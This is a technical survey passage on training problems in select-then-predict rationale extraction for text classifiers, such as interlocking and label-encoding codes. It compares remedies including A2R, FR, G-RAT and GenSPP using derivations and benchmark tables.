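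We can compare two select-then-predict systems by giving each predictor the words that the other system selected. If the predicted labels stay the same, the two selections are probably interchangeable as evidence. If the labels change, one selector may be using a code that only its own predictor has learned, although a predictor can also fail on a selection that contains no such code but is unfamiliar to it.

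Stability does not prove faithfulness. A method that always highlights the first three words is perfectly stable under retraining and one-for-one rewording, regardless of how the classifier makes its predictions.

Even harmless instability matters to the people who receive the explanations. Zafar and colleagues point out that two users could get different reasons for the same prediction, and might act on them when deciding whether to invest in a financial product. A developer with several trained models could instead show how many of the models selected each word. Loncour and colleagues also favor looking at the whole distribution of explanations, but note that it gives the reader more to interpret than a single explanation does.

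## How selector and predictor lock into a poor choice, and the attention-based remedy

A selector and a predictor trained together can settle on poor rationales even when better ones would give a lower loss. The predictor learns only from the words the selector currently keeps, so it gets better at using those and stays bad at using others. If the selector then switches to a better rationale, the prediction gets worse, and training pushes the selector back to its old choice. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* introduced the term "interlocking" for this.

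*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a negative review of a beer's aroma. The reviewer complains that "stale cereal grains dominate", but the selector in Lei and colleagues' design keeps only a dash, and the predictor still predicts the negative label. An untrained selector chooses more or less at random, so it may happen to keep dashes more often in negative reviews. Once the predictor has learned this association, the selector can get a low loss by keeping a dash.

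The dash has become a code, so this is also a case of degeneration, the word Liu and colleagues use for the whole problem. But a selector can also get stuck on evidence that is genuine but weak. Better training should help an interlocked pair, because its loss is higher than it could be, but it won't remove a good code, which can have as low a loss as the best evidence.

### A game with two sentences

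Suppose every review has two sentences, one of which is better evidence for the label. The selector keeps one of them, and the predictor can specialize in either. The paper assigns these invented losses to the four combinations:

| | Predictor specialized in the better sentence | Predictor specialized in the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

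The loss is lowest, at 1, when the selector and predictor both settle on the better sentence. If both settle on the worse one, the loss is 2. It would rise to 10 if only the selector switched and to 20 if only the predictor did. Neither can lower the loss alone, so this state is a Nash equilibrium.

Now let p be the probability that the selector keeps the better sentence. The expected loss is a weighted average of the two entries in a column:

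- With a predictor specialized in the better sentence, it is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 20 = 20 − 19p.
- With a predictor specialized in the worse sentence, it is p × 10 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 + 8p.

The best achievable loss is the smaller of the two. It is 2 at p = 0, rises to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, where the two lines cross, and then falls to 1 at p = 1. Training that starts at p = 0 stays there, because raising p to 0.1 would raise the loss to 2.8. If the predictor adapts fully at every step, a selector that starts at p = 0.5 also ends up with the worse sentence, because the best achievable loss is 6 there and falls as p falls. With these numbers, the selector has to start above 2/3 to reach the better solution.

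A real predictor could learn to use both sentences. If a single predictor had a loss of 1 on the better sentence and 2 on the worse one, the best achievable loss would be 2 − p, which falls steadily as p rises to 1. The hump in the middle therefore exists only to the extent that improving on one sentence makes the predictor worse on the other. But a selector at p = 0 never gives the predictor the better sentence, so even a very capable predictor cannot learn to use it.

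### Why the loss has several low points

The paper proves a general version of this. Suppose the selector keeps exactly one sentence of a text X, and keeps sentence i with probability πᵢ(X). For a predictor f with weights θ, the average loss is:

L(π, θ) = E[ Σ πᵢ(X) × ℓ(Y, f(sentence i; θ)) ], summed over the sentences

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy. If θ is fixed, the loss on each sentence is a fixed number, and L is the average of these losses weighted by the selection probabilities. L is therefore linear in π, like the two lines in the game.

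Let L*(π) be the loss with the best predictor for π. Take any two selectors, π¹ and π², and mix them in the proportions β and 1 − β. Then:

L*(βπ¹ + (1 − β)π²) = min over θ of [β L(π¹, θ) + (1 − β) L(π², θ)] ≥ β L*(π¹) + (1 − β) L*(π²)

The first step uses linearity. The inequality holds because the middle expression needs one predictor for both selectors, while the right-hand side can use the best predictor for each. This inequality is the definition of a concave function. In the game, p = 2/3 mixes one part "always worse" with two parts "always better". A shared predictor has a loss of 7.3 there, while two separate predictors would average 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.3.

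A concave loss has its local minima only at the corners, where the selector makes a definite choice for every text, unless the loss is flat somewhere. We want definite choices, but there are many corners, and training tends to move downhill to a nearby one. The theorem doesn't prove that bad local minima exist on any particular dataset, since a straight line such as 2 − p is also concave.

The same proof applies to rationales of many words if π gives the probability of each complete mask. When a selector draws each word independently, the probability of a mask is a product of word probabilities. The best achievable loss is then concave in any one word's probability when the others are fixed, but not necessarily in all of them together.

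Better gradient estimates don't solve the problem. Policy gradients estimate the slope of this loss, and following an accurate estimate can still lead to the wrong corner. According to the paper, sparse attention methods, including SPECTRA, should interlock too, because a sentence with a weight of exactly zero never reaches the predictor.

### What changes with soft attention

Soft attention gives every sentence a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the predictor receives all the sentences scaled by their weights. It therefore averages the inputs before the predictor and loss function are applied, rather than averaging the losses afterwards. If the loss is convex in the input, the benefit of averaging first can outweigh the disadvantage of sharing one predictor.

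Let α be the attention weights, Lₐ(α, θ) the loss of the soft predictor, and Lₐ*(α) its loss with the best θ. The paper proves that Lₐ* is convex, so that every low point is a global minimum, under three conditions:

1. For every fixed θ, Lₐ is strongly convex in α with constant μ. The loss at a mix of two sets of weights is then below the average of the two losses by at least (μ/2) β(1 − β) d², where d is the distance between the two sets.
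2. A predictor tuned to other weights α′ has a loss at most (l/2) d² above that of the best predictor for α, where d is the distance between α and α′.
3. μ is at least as large as l.

The proof applies the best predictor for the mix to each of the two original sets of weights. By the second condition, this raises the loss by at most (l/2) β(1 − β) d² on average. By the first, mixing lowers the loss by at least (μ/2) β(1 − β) d². The decrease is enough to offset the increase if μ ≥ l.

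These conditions are hard to check in a trained network, and the paper acknowledges that some of the assumptions may not be verifiable in practice. It argues that the strong convexity of cross-entropy can compensate for some non-convexity in the predictor, and that limiting the predictor's capacity helps with the second condition. It also gives a special case with an unlimited predictor and word vectors that all point in different directions.

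That special case has a gap, because the weights can encode the label. Suppose the only texts are "the beer shines", which is positive, and "the beer stinks", which is negative. One attention rule gives the three words weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in the positive text and 0.4, 0.6 and 0 in the negative one. A second rule swaps these weights between the texts. An unlimited predictor can read the label from the weights under either rule, so both have a loss of 0. Averaging the rules gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for both texts, and the loss rises to 0.69. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the loss isn't convex here. If every weight is above zero, an unlimited predictor can recover every word whatever the weights are. The loss is then constant, which makes it convex but gives the selector no guidance.

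Soft attention is also a poor explanation by itself. A predictor that receives some of both sentences has more information than one that receives only one, so the loss is usually lowest somewhere between the corners, where the worse sentence may even have the larger weight. At the corners, soft attention keeps a single sentence, so both kinds of predictor have the same loss. The paper therefore aims for a loss between the two curves, with the convexity of soft attention and the definite selection of a mask.

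### How A2R combines the two

A2R, short for attention-to-rationale, adds an auxiliary predictor to the usual selector and predictor. The selector computes one set of attention weights, α(X), with two uses:

- The auxiliary predictor, or soft predictor, encodes the full text with a GRU and weights the resulting vectors by α(X).
- The mask keeps the q% of sentences or words with the highest weights, and the rationale predictor encodes only the masked text.

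The two predictors share a GRU but have separate output layers. They also have different objectives:

- The rationale predictor minimizes L_r + λ × JS.
- The selector and the soft predictor minimize Lₐ + λ × JS.

L_r and Lₐ are the two predictors' cross-entropy losses. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much their outputs differ. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average A, it is:

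JS = ½ Σ P log(P/A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/A), summed over the labels

The divergence between the two predictors' outputs is 0 if they are identical and at most 0.69. Suppose a review is positive, and the soft predictor gives that label a probability of 0.9 while the rationale predictor gives it 0.6. The divergence is then 0.063. With λ = 1, the objective is 0.105 + 0.063 = 0.168 for the selector and the soft predictor, and 0.511 + 0.063 = 0.574 for the rationale predictor.

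All the selector's gradients come through the soft predictor, because they are steadier than policy gradients. The rationale predictor influences the selector only as a target, since the JS term pulls the soft predictor's output toward the rationale predictor's. The selector is therefore never directly rewarded for choosing words that work well in the rationale predictor. In the theory, the selector instead moves downhill on a loss between the two curves, so the theory is better seen as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

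After training, A2R discards the soft predictor. The label then comes from the masked text alone.

### Planted traps

The experiments on beer reviews use GRUs and keep one sentence per review. In the first test, the researchers trained the rationale predictor on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data) before joint training. The first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance. It contains the human highlight in only 0.5% of the test reviews for aroma and 0.2% for palate, so a system that keeps it has almost certainly locked into a poor choice.

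The second test adds a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review but leaves the test reviews unchanged. At a strength of 0.8, the mark indicates the label correctly 80% of the time, slightly less often than the real evidence does. The table compares A2R with Lei and colleagues' design, with all figures in percent.

| Test | Token F1, Lei and colleagues' design | Token F1, A2R | First sentence kept, Lei and colleagues' design | First sentence kept, A2R |
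|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 epochs | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Aroma, 15 epochs | 49.3 | 51.7 | 31.2 | 35.7 |
| Aroma, 20 epochs | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5 | 41.5 |
| Palate, 10 epochs | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 27.5 |
| Palate, 15 epochs | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1 | 58.0 |
| Palate, 20 epochs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Aroma, punctuation 0.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Aroma, punctuation 0.75 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
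| Aroma, punctuation 0.8 | 3.4 | 53.2 | 99.9 | 29.8 |
| Palate, punctuation 0.7 | 47.3 | 50.1 | 24.3 | 18.8 |
| Palate, punctuation 0.75 | 0.6 | 47.9 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| Palate, punctuation 0.8 | 0.6 | 43.5 | 100.0 | 29.6 |

A2R escapes most of the traps, though often only partly. After 20 epochs on aroma, it still kept the first sentence in 41.5% of reviews. Label accuracy is a poor indicator of the failures. With punctuation at 0.8 on aroma, Lei and colleagues' design reached 83.3% accuracy even though its rationales were almost all wrong, compared with 85.8% for A2R.

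Neither system escaped after 20 epochs on palate. The researchers repeated that test with λ = 0, so that the selector trained purely on soft attention, which in theory should not interlock. Token F1 was still 2.2%, and the system kept the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews. They suspect that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients almost vanished. The two predictors share a GRU, so pretraining one probably affected the other. The convexity theorem assumes the best possible predictor for each set of weights, so it does not rule out interlocking when the predictor has practically stopped learning.

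### Results on ordinary reviews

The advantage is smaller without a planted trap. The table gives token F1 in percent. The complement method, the remedy from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, uses an auxiliary predictor on the unselected words.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 |
| Complement method | 68.2 | 66.7 | 50.3 |
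| HardKuma | 71.5 | 68.1 | 46.7 |
| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 |

The training records fit the theory reasonably well. When Lei and colleagues' design trained on aroma or palate, it kept sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews throughout the first seven epochs. On palate, it also kept sentences about aroma in more than 20% of reviews throughout the first six epochs. Neither pattern appeared on appearance, where A2R gained almost nothing.

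However, label accuracy on palate was almost the same for Lei and colleagues' design (83.8%) and A2R (84.0%), although escaping interlocking should improve the prediction as well as the rationale. Ratings for different aspects are correlated, so a sentence about aroma may predict the palate rating almost as well as one about palate. A2R may therefore have found a rationale that people prefer without finding a much better solution to the training problem.

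The results table reports standard deviations across runs only for A2R (0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 points of token F1), so it can't show that the second predictor reduces the variation between runs.

On movie reviews, where both systems selected separate words, Lei and colleagues' design reached a token F1 of 24.1 and A2R reached 34.9. A BERT version of Lei and colleagues' design had scored 32.2. Values of λ from 0.1 to 2 all worked reasonably well on beer reviews. Raising λ gradually from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, which was meant to let the soft predictor find a good region first, made almost every result slightly worse.

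An outside comparison was less favorable to A2R. While developing FR, Liu and colleagues rebuilt A2R to select separate words and tested it on beer and hotel reviews.

| Reviews | Token F1, Lei and colleagues' design | Token F1, A2R |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Beer, aroma | 58.1 | 63.2 |
| Beer, palate | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 37.2 |
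| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 33.3 |

The average difference is close to zero, but A2R did much worse on palate, the aspect where it had gained most in the original experiments. Its label accuracy there was also lower, at 81.2% against 90.0%. Any single row is weak evidence, because Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and don't report variation across runs. Still, A2R's benefit on ordinary reviews seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

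### Shared encoders and slower predictors

FR, the rival method, has no auxiliary predictor. Its selector and predictor share an encoder, so the predictor's encoder also processes the full text. In the test with 20 epochs of pretraining on the first sentence, FR reached a token F1 of 70.6% on aroma and 52.9% on palate, where A2R had scored 0.6%. *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) later reported 72.7% and 59.0% using an attention-based guide that is trained separately and discarded afterwards. These two systems select words, while A2R selected whole sentences in this test, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a system can recover from a poor selection on palate.

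Liu and colleagues also tested joint training that started from a faulty selector. They first trained the selector to keep or drop a review's first word according to the label, and began joint training on the palate aspect when this choice matched the label 71.3% of the time. Lei and colleagues' design then predicted 84.1% of labels correctly, but its token F1 was only 10.8% because the predictor had adapted to the faulty selector. FR, starting from a similarly trained selector, reached a token F1 of 58.1%.

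They found another remedy, which is to slow the predictor's learning. In Lei and colleagues' design, the predictor adapts faster than the selector, and rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate (the size of its training steps) was about a fifth of the selector's. In the two-sentence game, a slower predictor would take longer to specialize, giving the selector more time to try both sentences. Slowing the predictor would presumably help less if it had already specialized in the wrong sentence.

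*Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a method and offered a theoretical reason for it. The argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a predictor's output per unit of distance between two inputs. If a predictor gives one rationale a 0.9 probability of being positive and another a probability of 0.1, the two must be at least 0.2 apart when the constant is 4, and at least 2 apart when it is 0.4. In hotel reviews, random selections from positive and negative reviews were much closer together than human highlights were. A predictor with a small constant should therefore struggle to separate meaningless rationales, and a lower learning rate tends to keep the constant small. The argument assumes that rationales far apart are usually informative, which would fail if the selector encoded the label with two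 very different but meaningless words.

The 2023 paper also points out that a selector and predictor, which share an objective, converge easily but can converge to any of several states. This differs from the problem in adversarial training, where two networks have opposing objectives and may never converge.

### Training in three stages

Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, object that A2R handles only one aspect at a time, needs a suitable λ and can't guarantee an escape. Their system learns from a beer's overall rating alone but produces five rationales, ideally one for each aspect. It trains in three stages:

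1. The selector and predictor train together on the label loss and a contrastive loss.
2. The predictor stays frozen while a new selector, with fresh starting weights, trains on the contrastive loss alone.
3. The selector stays frozen while the predictor trains on both losses again.

The contrastive loss treats the five rationales as five groups. For two rationales i and j from the same group but different reviews, it includes the term:

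−log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ], summed over all rationales k other than i

Here z is a rationale's vector, and the temperature τ is 0.07. The loss is low when rationales in the same group have similar vectors and rationales in different groups have dissimilar ones. It needs no labels, because it is already known which of the system's five outputs each rationale came from.

The second stage has to use a different loss from the first. In the two-sentence game, a frozen predictor that had specialized in the worse sentence would give a new selector a loss of 2 + 8p, which would lead it back to p = 0. With the contrastive loss, the selector no longer depends on how well that predictor predicts the label, but it still depends on the vectors the predictor's encoder learned in the first stage. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based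 Learning*, point out that interlocking can occur during that stage and leave a poor predictor.

With short rationales, average token F1 rose from 34.4 under ordinary training to 46.5, while label accuracy barely changed (90.9% and 90.6%). However, the five published scores for ordinary training average 30.0, not 34.4, so one of the figures must be wrong. F1 rose from 26.9 to 68.3 for overall impression and from 37.0 to 59.8 for appearance, but fell from 33.2 to 27.5 for taste. With longer rationales, average F1 rose only from 42.4 to 45.6.

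The contrastive loss alone, without labels, reached 45.0 with longer rationales and 36.1 with short ones. Nearly all of the gain with longer rationales could therefore come from making the five rationales differ from one another. The stages seem to matter more for short rationales, but Li and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs and didn't test whether the method recovers from a planted trap.

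### Replacing joint training with a search

Ruggeri and Signorelli avoid training the two networks against each other at all. Their system, GenSPP, finds the selector with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by combining and altering the best of them:

1. Create 50 selectors with random weights.
2. Freeze each selector and train a new predictor from scratch on its rationales for three epochs.
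3. Score each selector by its predictor's loss and by the length and continuity of its rationales.
4. Choose pairs of selectors, favoring high scores, and create new ones by swapping part of their weights and adding a little random noise.
5. Train and score a new predictor for each new selector, then keep 50 selectors, half of them the best and the others drawn at random in favor of high scores.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 100 generations.

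No predictor in this process has adapted to an earlier selector. In the two-sentence game, the predictor is trained on whichever sentence the selector keeps, so the loss is 1 for the better sentence and 2 for the worse one. The search compares only these two losses, and the losses of 10 and 20 that keep the selector and predictor locked never arise.

The search doesn't need gradients for the selector either, so the score can take any form. Ruggeri and Signorelli multiply (1 − prediction loss) by (1 − rationale penalty) and take the square root. A selector with a loss of 0 and a penalty of 1 scores 0, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. Adding the loss and the penalty would rate the two equally. A threshold on the prediction loss is meant to make the search find accurate selectors before it shortens their rationales.

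They tested GenSPP on two datasets. The first contains artificial strings of 20 characters, in which one of three short patterns determines the class. The second contains HateXplain posts of up to 30 tokens, with hateful and offensive posts in one class and normal posts in the other. They compared GenSPP with four gradient-trained systems: FR; Hu and Yu's G-RAT; MGR, which trains several selectors with one predictor; and MCD, which uses an auxiliary predictor on the full text. The table gives means over five seeds, with standard deviations for token F1.

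| System | Strings, token F1 | Posts, token F1 | Posts, F1 on labels | Posts, words kept | Posts, minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 54.1 ± 4.0 | 31.2 ± 2.6 | 72.1 | 25.6% | 2.5 |
| MGR | 50.3 ± 11.2 | 29.4 ± 4.8 | 71.1 | 25.3% | 3.3 |
| MCD | 65.7 ± 3.8 | 27.9 ± 1.7 | 70.4 | 25.1% | 2.8 |
| G-RAT | 50.2 ± 7.8 | 36.2 ± 1.6 | 73.9 | 24.7% | 4.8 |
| GenSPP | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 42.6 ± 0.7 | 69.7 | 6.5% | about 78 |

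GenSPP's rationales match the correct words best, and its scores vary least between seeds. These results include a spread for every system, unlike the A2R results.

Much of GenSPP's advantage on posts comes from the length of its rationales. Human highlights cover an average of 12% of a post, while the other systems had a target of 22%. When Ruggeri and Signorelli lowered the target to 10%, G-RAT kept 13% of the words and its token F1 rose to 40.4 ± 3.3, about two points below GenSPP. GenSPP also learned to select nothing in normal posts, where people have little to highlight either. However, an empty rationale then signals the label, and a reader can't see what the selector checked before leaving it empty.

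They also ran a version of the selector trap, using a selector that had learned to signal the label with the first word. On posts, FR's token F1 fell to 7.2 and G-RAT's to 34.3, while GenSPP scored 39.9 after 100 generations and 42.8 after 150. GenSPP had an easier start, since only one of its 50 initial selectors had this fault.

The search is slow. A run on posts takes 16 to 31 times as long as a run of one of the other systems, and a run on strings takes about 36 minutes, compared with 7 to 9. Training the candidates in parallel would shorten this. The networks are also tiny. The predictor for posts has about 2,100 trainable weights, compared with 110 million in BERT. These experiments do not show that the search would work for a selector of BERT's size or for a review of 145 words.

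Ruggeri and Signorelli deliberately left out the beer and hotel reviews. They found that some data had leaked between the training, development and test sets, and they object that the test sets are small and have highlights from only one annotator per review. The same objections apply to the beer and hotel results for A2R and FR.

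## Other auxiliary predictors and what each one corrects

A2R's extra predictor gives the selector smoother gradients, which can help it move away from a poor selection. Other auxiliary predictors receive different inputs and correct different faults. The main experiments on them measure overlap with human highlights or label accuracy but don't compare the words selected in two training runs, so we can infer little about stability from even a large improvement.

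### A predictor for the unselected words

Given the text "great cast, great script", a selector can get close to the lowest loss by keeping only one "great", and the basic design doesn't penalize it for omitting the other. The selector can also omit all the evidence and pass the label to the predictor through a code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* addresses both problems by adding a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale.

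Let L_p be the ordinary predictor's cross-entropy loss and L_u the complement predictor's. Each predictor minimizes its own loss, and the selector minimizes:

L_p + λ × max(L_p − L_u + h, 0) + penalties for length and scattered words

The middle term is zero when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the ordinary predictor's by at least h. The selector therefore cooperates with the ordinary predictor and trains against the complement predictor. Its gradients come from REINFORCE, using accuracy instead of the two losses to keep the rewards bounded. The finished system needs only the selector and the ordinary predictor.

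With h = 0.5 and λ = 1, if the selector keeps one "great", each predictor receives one and has a loss of 0.11, so the first two terms add up to 0.61. If it keeps both, L_p is 0.05 and L_u is 0.69, so the second term is zero and their sum is 0.05. A length penalty of 0.06 per word, which was enough to exclude the second "great" under the basic loss, is now too small to exclude it.

The complement predictor also discourages the selector from encoding the label in the positions of the words it keeps. If the selector keeps the first word of positive texts and the last word of negative ones, the remaining text has a gap at the start or the end. The complement predictor can infer the label from that gap as well as from the evidence left in the text.

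The paper proves that a selection is optimal for this loss if it is sufficient and compact and leaves little evidence in the rest of the text. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a selection, and it doesn't rule out a selector that predicts the label internally and then keeps all the words that support it.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* retested the design with BERT in 2025. On movie reviews, adding the complement predictor raised comprehensiveness from 0.21 to 0.35 but lowered token F1 from 0.51 to 0.47. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, comprehensiveness rose from 0.37 to 0.47 and token F1 from 0.27 to 0.29. The complement predictor seems to move evidence into the rationale, as its loss rewards, but this hardly changes agreement with human rationales.

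### Predictors that receive the whole text

A predictor that trains only on rationales can fail on full texts. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested predictors of Lei and colleagues' design on full hotel reviews. The predictor for service recognized only 1% of the positive reviews, and the one for cleanliness recognized none, although both predicted the labels well from rationales. Some loss of accuracy is normal on unfamiliar inputs, but a predictor that had learned to recognize praise for a hotel should have done better.

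The DAR method first trains an auxiliary predictor on full texts and then freezes it. The selector minimizes the sum of the ordinary and frozen predictors' losses on the rationale, plus the usual length and continuity penalties. The ordinary predictor minimizes only its own loss. DAR discards the frozen predictor after training.

For the negative beer review from which a selector kept only a dash, an ordinary predictor that has adapted to the dash might give the negative label a probability of 0.95 when it receives the dash, but only 0.6 when it receives "stale cereal grains dominate". The losses are 0.05 and 0.51, so the selector keeps choosing the dash. The frozen predictor has never learned to associate the dash with the negative label. If it gives that label a probability of 0.5 for the dash and 0.95 for the phrase, the two predictors' losses add up to 0.74 for the dash and 0.56 for the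 phrase. The phrase then becomes the better choice before the ordinary predictor has adapted to it.

The frozen predictor has the opposite weakness to the ordinary one, because it was trained on full texts but must classify fragments. The selector could find fragments that the predictor responds to strongly for no good reason. If the predictor relies on a misleading correlation, its fixed weights also prevent it from unlearning that correlation, and the selector will learn to select the corresponding words.

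Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, had already used a full-text predictor, but to train the ordinary predictor instead of the selector. Their method, DMR, adds two terms to the ordinary predictor's loss:

- Output matching is the cross-entropy between the full-text predictor's probabilities and those that the ordinary predictor assigns given the rationale.
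- Feature matching runs the ordinary predictor on both the full texts and the rationales in a batch, and compares the averages of its internal features and the spread and shape of their distributions.

Neither term sends gradients to the selector, so the selector benefits only if the predictor gives it better feedback. Feature matching is also a loose constraint because it compares whole batches. Suppose a feature is 0.2 for one full text and 0.8 for another, but 0.8 and 0.2 for their respective rationales. The average and spread are the same for the texts and the rationales, so the loss is zero even though both rationales have the wrong value. Output matching compares each text with its own rationale, so it could correct such a swap.

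Huang and colleagues built DMR on an earlier system, CAR, whose selector receives the true label along with the text. With about a tenth of the words selected, DMR raised CAR's token F1 from 59.9% to 64.7% on beer appearance, from 40.1% to 54.3% on aroma and from 50.9% to 51.7% on palate. The gains on hotel reviews were 1.4 to 2.5 points. A selector that receives the true label can pass it on through the words it selects, so accuracy from these rationales would show little about how well the system classifies new texts. Liu and colleagues left DMR's accuracy out of their comparison for this reason.

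G-RAT, the method from Hu and Yu, uses a full-text guide to correct both the selector and the predictor. The guide's attention layer gives every word a weight, with the weights summing to 1. G-RAT divides each weight by the average and caps the result at 1. If five words have weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is 0.2, and the results are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1. These become targets for the selector, and the first extra loss term, L_guide, is the cross-entropy between them and the selector's output. The second, L_match, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the guide's prediction and the prediction from the rationale. The selector and the predictor minimize their usual loss plus:

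5τ × L_guide + (1 − τ) × L_match

Here τ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the guide first influences which words the selector keeps and later how the predictor uses them. Hu and Yu add random noise to the attention weights to discourage position codes. The guide trains only on its own label loss, so the other two networks can't influence it, and G-RAT discards it after training.

The table gives token F1 in percent on beer reviews, with about as many words selected as people highlighted. Hu and Yu list the same scores for DMR and A2R as Liu and colleagues do, so the two sets of results appear to use the same setup. In FR, the selector and predictor share an encoder.

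| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design, from the FR experiments | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Lei and colleagues' design, Hu and Yu's version | 70.3 | 58.8 | 50.6 |
| DMR | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 |
| DAR | 79.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 |
| G-RAT | 84.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 |

FR, DAR and G-RAT are well ahead on appearance and aroma. On palate, the two versions of the same basic design differ by 15 points, more than the gap between the better version and any of the newer methods. These comparisons don't include the spread over seeds, so the ranking among the top three isn't reliable.

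Both of G-RAT's extra terms seem to help, since its token F1 on aroma fell from 76.6% to 65.3% without L_guide and to 69.2% without L_match. Liu and colleagues tested DAR with BERT only on appearance, where it reached 72.8%, compared with 20.5% for the basic design.

Hu and Yu also tested recovery from a selector that had learned to signal the label with the first word. Their test was harder than the one in the FR experiments because they kept the length and continuity penalties while training the faulty selector. When the signal matched the label about 60% of the time, G-RAT reached a token F1 of 61.5% on palate, and FR reached only 0.2%. At about 75%, G-RAT failed too, with a token F1 of 1.1%, although it still predicted 82.6% of the labels correctly. The guide had started from the faulty selector's weights, so it wasn't entirely independent of that selector.

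### One network in several roles

FR's shared encoder has to process full texts for the selector, so it can't specialize in the fragments the predictor receives. FR adds no loss term and keeps all its components at test time. In a 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the benefit depended on the length of the rationale. With about 10% of the words selected, FR's token F1 on the three beer aspects was only 0.5 to 2 points above that of Lei and colleagues' design. At 20%, it was 8 points higher on appearance and 20 points higher on aroma, but 7 points lower on palate. Liu and colleagues used one random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

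*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (RTP) uses a single transformer as selector, classifier and complement classifier. The transformer outputs mask values for the correct class. Like MaRC, RTP uses mask values to make two altered texts, one that keeps the words with high values and one that keeps the rest. The same transformer then classifies both texts.

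The training loss combines the ordinary cross-entropy on the full text, the cross-entropy on the kept words, and a penalty if the other words still give the correct class a probability above a small threshold. Two further terms keep the masks short and smooth. Gradients from the altered texts pass back through the transformer to the mask values, but training doesn't adjust the transformer to classify those texts better. Because the classifier isn't trained to decode the masks, word selection and classification have no direct way to develop a shared code.

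RTP keeps the whole transformer at test time and predicts from the full text, so its rationale is closer to a post-hoc explanation. The table compares it with joint systems and with Shapley value sampling on movie reviews, all using BERT. Token F1 is measured on rationales of the same length as the human highlights.

| Method | F1 on labels | Token F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
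|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| With complement predictor | 0.955 | 0.465 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.486 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.965 | 0.426 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.544 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

On the invasion biology abstracts, each labelled with one or more of ten hypotheses, RTP had a larger lead in token F1, scoring 0.416 against 0.286 for the best of these joint systems. RTP can produce a different rationale for each hypothesis an abstract supports, while the joint systems in the table produce only one per abstract. RTP's sufficiency was worse there, at 0.088, compared with −0.012 for Shapley value sampling.

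The comprehensiveness scores are biased in RTP's favor for two reasons. RTP's training loss rewards almost exactly what the scores measure, and each joint system is scored using its own predictor, which was trained on rationales, so full texts are unlike its training inputs. The paper measures more than overlap with human highlights, but it reports no spread over seeds and doesn't measure stability.

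### A teacher that passes on its rationales

Small networks have particular trouble with joint training, because the selector needs a good predictor to learn from and the predictor needs good selections. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) addresses this with a larger select-then-predict system that has already been through joint training. In this method, REKD, a smaller student system minimizes:

0.3 × (its own loss) + 0.7 × (0.5 × selection mismatch + τ² × prediction mismatch)

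Both mismatches are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher selects a word with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5, that word adds 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37, to the selection mismatch. The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1, so the student first learns the teacher's rough preferences and later its definite choices. A high temperature weakens the gradients of the prediction term, and the τ² factor compensates for this. The teacher doesn't change during this training, and only the student is used at test time.

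On IMDB movie reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, REKD raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% for a system built on BERT Small and from 86.3% to 89.2% for one built on the smaller BERT Mini. Both students did better than ordinary classifiers of the same size that had the full text (88.9% and 87.7%). The teacher's selections apparently helped the students ignore distracting passages, although the teacher's predictions may have contributed too.

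Experiments on images separate the effect of copying the teacher's selections from the effect of copying its predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the smallest student was 79.7% accurate without a teacher and 93.6% accurate with REKD. Copying only the selections gave 93.0%, while copying only the predictions gave 65.0%, which is worse than having no teacher. A student that copied a teacher of its own size reached 82%, so most of the gain came from the quality of the teacher's selections.

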